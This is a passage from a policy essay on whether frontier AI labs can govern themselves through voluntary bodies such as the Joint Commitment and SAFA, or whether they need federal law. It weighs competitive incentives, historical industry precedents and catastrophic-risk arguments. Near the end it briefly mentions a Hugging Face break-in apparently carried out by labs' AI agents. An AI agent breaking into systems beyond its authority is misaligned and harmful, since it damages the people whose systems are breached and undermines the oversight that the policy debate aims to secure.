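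The labs that want a law have their own reasons. Amodei argues that AI carries "very real risks" and that the industry should slow down, a view that Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis supported, according to The Straits Times. A lab that slowed down alone would fall behind its rivals, while a law would slow them too. A lab that already pays for extensive testing also gains commercially if its rivals have to pay for it too.

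A more cynical explanation is that a lab that expects a presidential veto can call for a law with little risk of being bound by it, and look responsible in the meantime. Public statements cannot show which explanation is right. Each lab's lobbying when a strong bill comes to a vote would be better evidence.

The labs' calls for regulation complicate the bargaining model, which assumes that every firm dislikes the law. A company that wants an agency with the power to block AI models might set up SAFA as an early version of that agency, but it has no reason to set up SAFA to avoid one. Meta and Nvidia fit the bargaining model better, but they found it easier to object than to join, as Glachant's work on lobbying would predict.

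### The argument that only outside regulation can bind the labs

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that voluntary standards are not enough to make labs decide in the public interest. In an earlier Brookings article, *With AI we need both competition and safety*, Wheeler and Blair Levin argue that without enforceable standards that apply to everyone, some companies will cut corners for profit in a "race to the bottom" and leave the rest of society to bear the consequences.

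Combined with the record of earlier industries, the case runs as follows:

1. Competition makes restraint costly for any lab that practises it.
2. Earlier industry bodies made firms follow costly rules only under certain conditions, above all that a firm which broke the rules had something to lose.
3. The AI labs do not meet those conditions.
4. The labs will therefore restrain themselves only if a law makes them.

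The first premise is strong. Suppose a lab delays a model for a month of testing and loses $1 billion in sales to its rivals. The tests cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and the disaster would cost the lab $20 billion and everyone else $500 billion. On average the delay saves the public $5 billion but the lab only $200 million, so a lab that counted only its own money would not wait. If every lab waited, customers would have nowhere better to go, and the delay might cost each lab only $100 million. All the labs would then gain by waiting, but each could gain more by releasing first while the others kept their word.

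The example exaggerates somewhat, because some testing pays for itself by catching faults that drive customers away, such as leaking their data or deleting their files. Huang told reporters after the White House meeting that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", which is largely right for faults like these. The conflict arises when a model mainly endangers people who are not its customers.

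The second premise rests on only about ten cases, mostly bodies that lasted long enough for historians to study. Responsible Care is a partial exception to it, since the program may have reduced accidents without effective penalties. But no case has turned up in which firms gave up a lot of money for years to benefit strangers when they had nothing to lose by stopping.

The third premise is true of the labs' arrangements so far. Neither the Joint Commitment nor the Dumfries principles carry a penalty, SAFA's powers are undefined, and no cloud provider or insurer is ready to cut off a careless lab. Federal purchasing rules could change this.

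That possibility weakens the conclusion, because the premises support only the claim that someone, not necessarily a legislature, must be able to penalize carelessness. Wheeler and Levin demand "an enforceable agreement", which a contract or a condition of purchase could partly provide. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that the only way to reduce the harms was through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself, a list that goes beyond a single statute. But private penalties raise antitrust problems, and the companies best placed to impose them are often the labs' owners or investors. A law looks like the most reliable way to bind every large American lab, even if it isn't the only way.

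A statute can also fail to bind if the agency behind it lacks inspectors, as at Davis-Besse, or people who understand the models.

In *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) offer a separate reason for legislation. They argue that many Americans do not trust AI and that only Congress can restore that trust, with rules that also give a voice to civil society and the people AI affects. Even a strict and honest industry body would not address this concern, because the public would have had no part in choosing its rules.

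### Three replies

The argument that a credible threat of legislation can substitute for a law applies less well to frontier AI labs than to video game makers. The threat seemed to work with video games, but labels cost the makers little. Restraint in developing frontier AI would cost the labs far more, and the threat they face is weaker.

Another argument is that a private body can start sooner. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, takes a similar view of the Joint Commitment. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions open. City Journal, a conservative magazine, goes further and argues that self-regulation is the approach most likely to produce sensible measures. It notes that most voters in both parties do not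 know which party has the better plan for AI.

History supports the argument about speed, since the utilities had begun to set up INPO before the official inquiry into Three Mile Island reported. Private rules can also become the basis for public ones, though for the electricity industry's standards that took 37 years and a huge blackout. Wildeford writes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that voluntary commitments are a better starting point than critics suppose, but argues that stronger measures will soon be necessary.

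Starting with voluntary rules can also weaken demand for strict ones, as in the experiments with voters and officials. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* discussed earlier promises under which labs would define dangerous thresholds and might halt development on reaching them. It called such policies useful as one layer of defence but not worth most of the safety movement's political energy. Campaigners who spend 2027 negotiating SAFA's rules will likewise have less time to work on a bill.

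The last reply is that self-regulation and law can be combined, because Congress could give an industry body legal force and put an agency over it. Lawfare's case for this starts from the first premise above, that each lab fears being the only one to slow down, and concludes that membership has to be compulsory. But a compulsory body needs a law, so this reply concedes the argument. The labs asked for something close to this arrangement and could not get the White House to agree.

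### Where AI differs from the earlier industries

AI changes faster than any of the industries in the older cases. Hollywood took four years to give its code a real penalty, and American shops took more than a decade to stop selling most violent games to children. Frontier labs release new models every few months. In September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the work of a House task force on AI, whose report was less than two years old. This pace favours a private body or an expert agency over detailed statutes, but it also makes delay more valuable to the labs. A law that arrives in 2029 might govern systems quite unlike those it was written for, and the labs would have had two more years to do as they liked.

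AI labs also face foreign competition, whereas an American nuclear utility did not lose customers to Chinese reactors while its own was shut for repairs. Chinese labs would probably not join SAFA, and an American law could keep their models out of American data centres but not stop their development. Zuckerberg's objection to delays depends on this competition, and it applies to a national law as much as to a voluntary code. Amodei's company has suggested a treaty with China, modelled on the Cold War arms agreements, to slow down AI systems that improve themselves. In September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to push for common rules. But as long as the most capable models are American, American rules would cover a large part of the danger even if no other country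 followed.

The most serious difference between AI and the earlier industries is that the first large AI accident might be too large to learn from. Three Mile Island frightened the utilities into action, and the harm it did was tolerable. The film, comics and tobacco companies all had years to respond to their critics. Bilal Chughtai, who had worked at Google DeepMind, wrote in September that AI "has the potential to kill us all". Huang said warnings of this kind were "not grounded on science".

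If Chughtai is right, any system that relies on punishing those responsible after a disaster will fail, whether the punishment comes from a court, an insurer or Congress. Someone would need the power to stop a model during training or before release, often on uncertain evidence, and the Joint Commitment leaves that decision with each company. But if Huang is right, the usual cycle of accident, alarm and reform may work tolerably well, and pre-release control would sacrifice useful products for little gain.

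The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence that warnings can come early. It did limited damage, outsiders found out about it, and the president and six companies signed a response within months. Most of the industries above took longer to respond, but this response contains no penalty for a lab whose agents commit another break-in.
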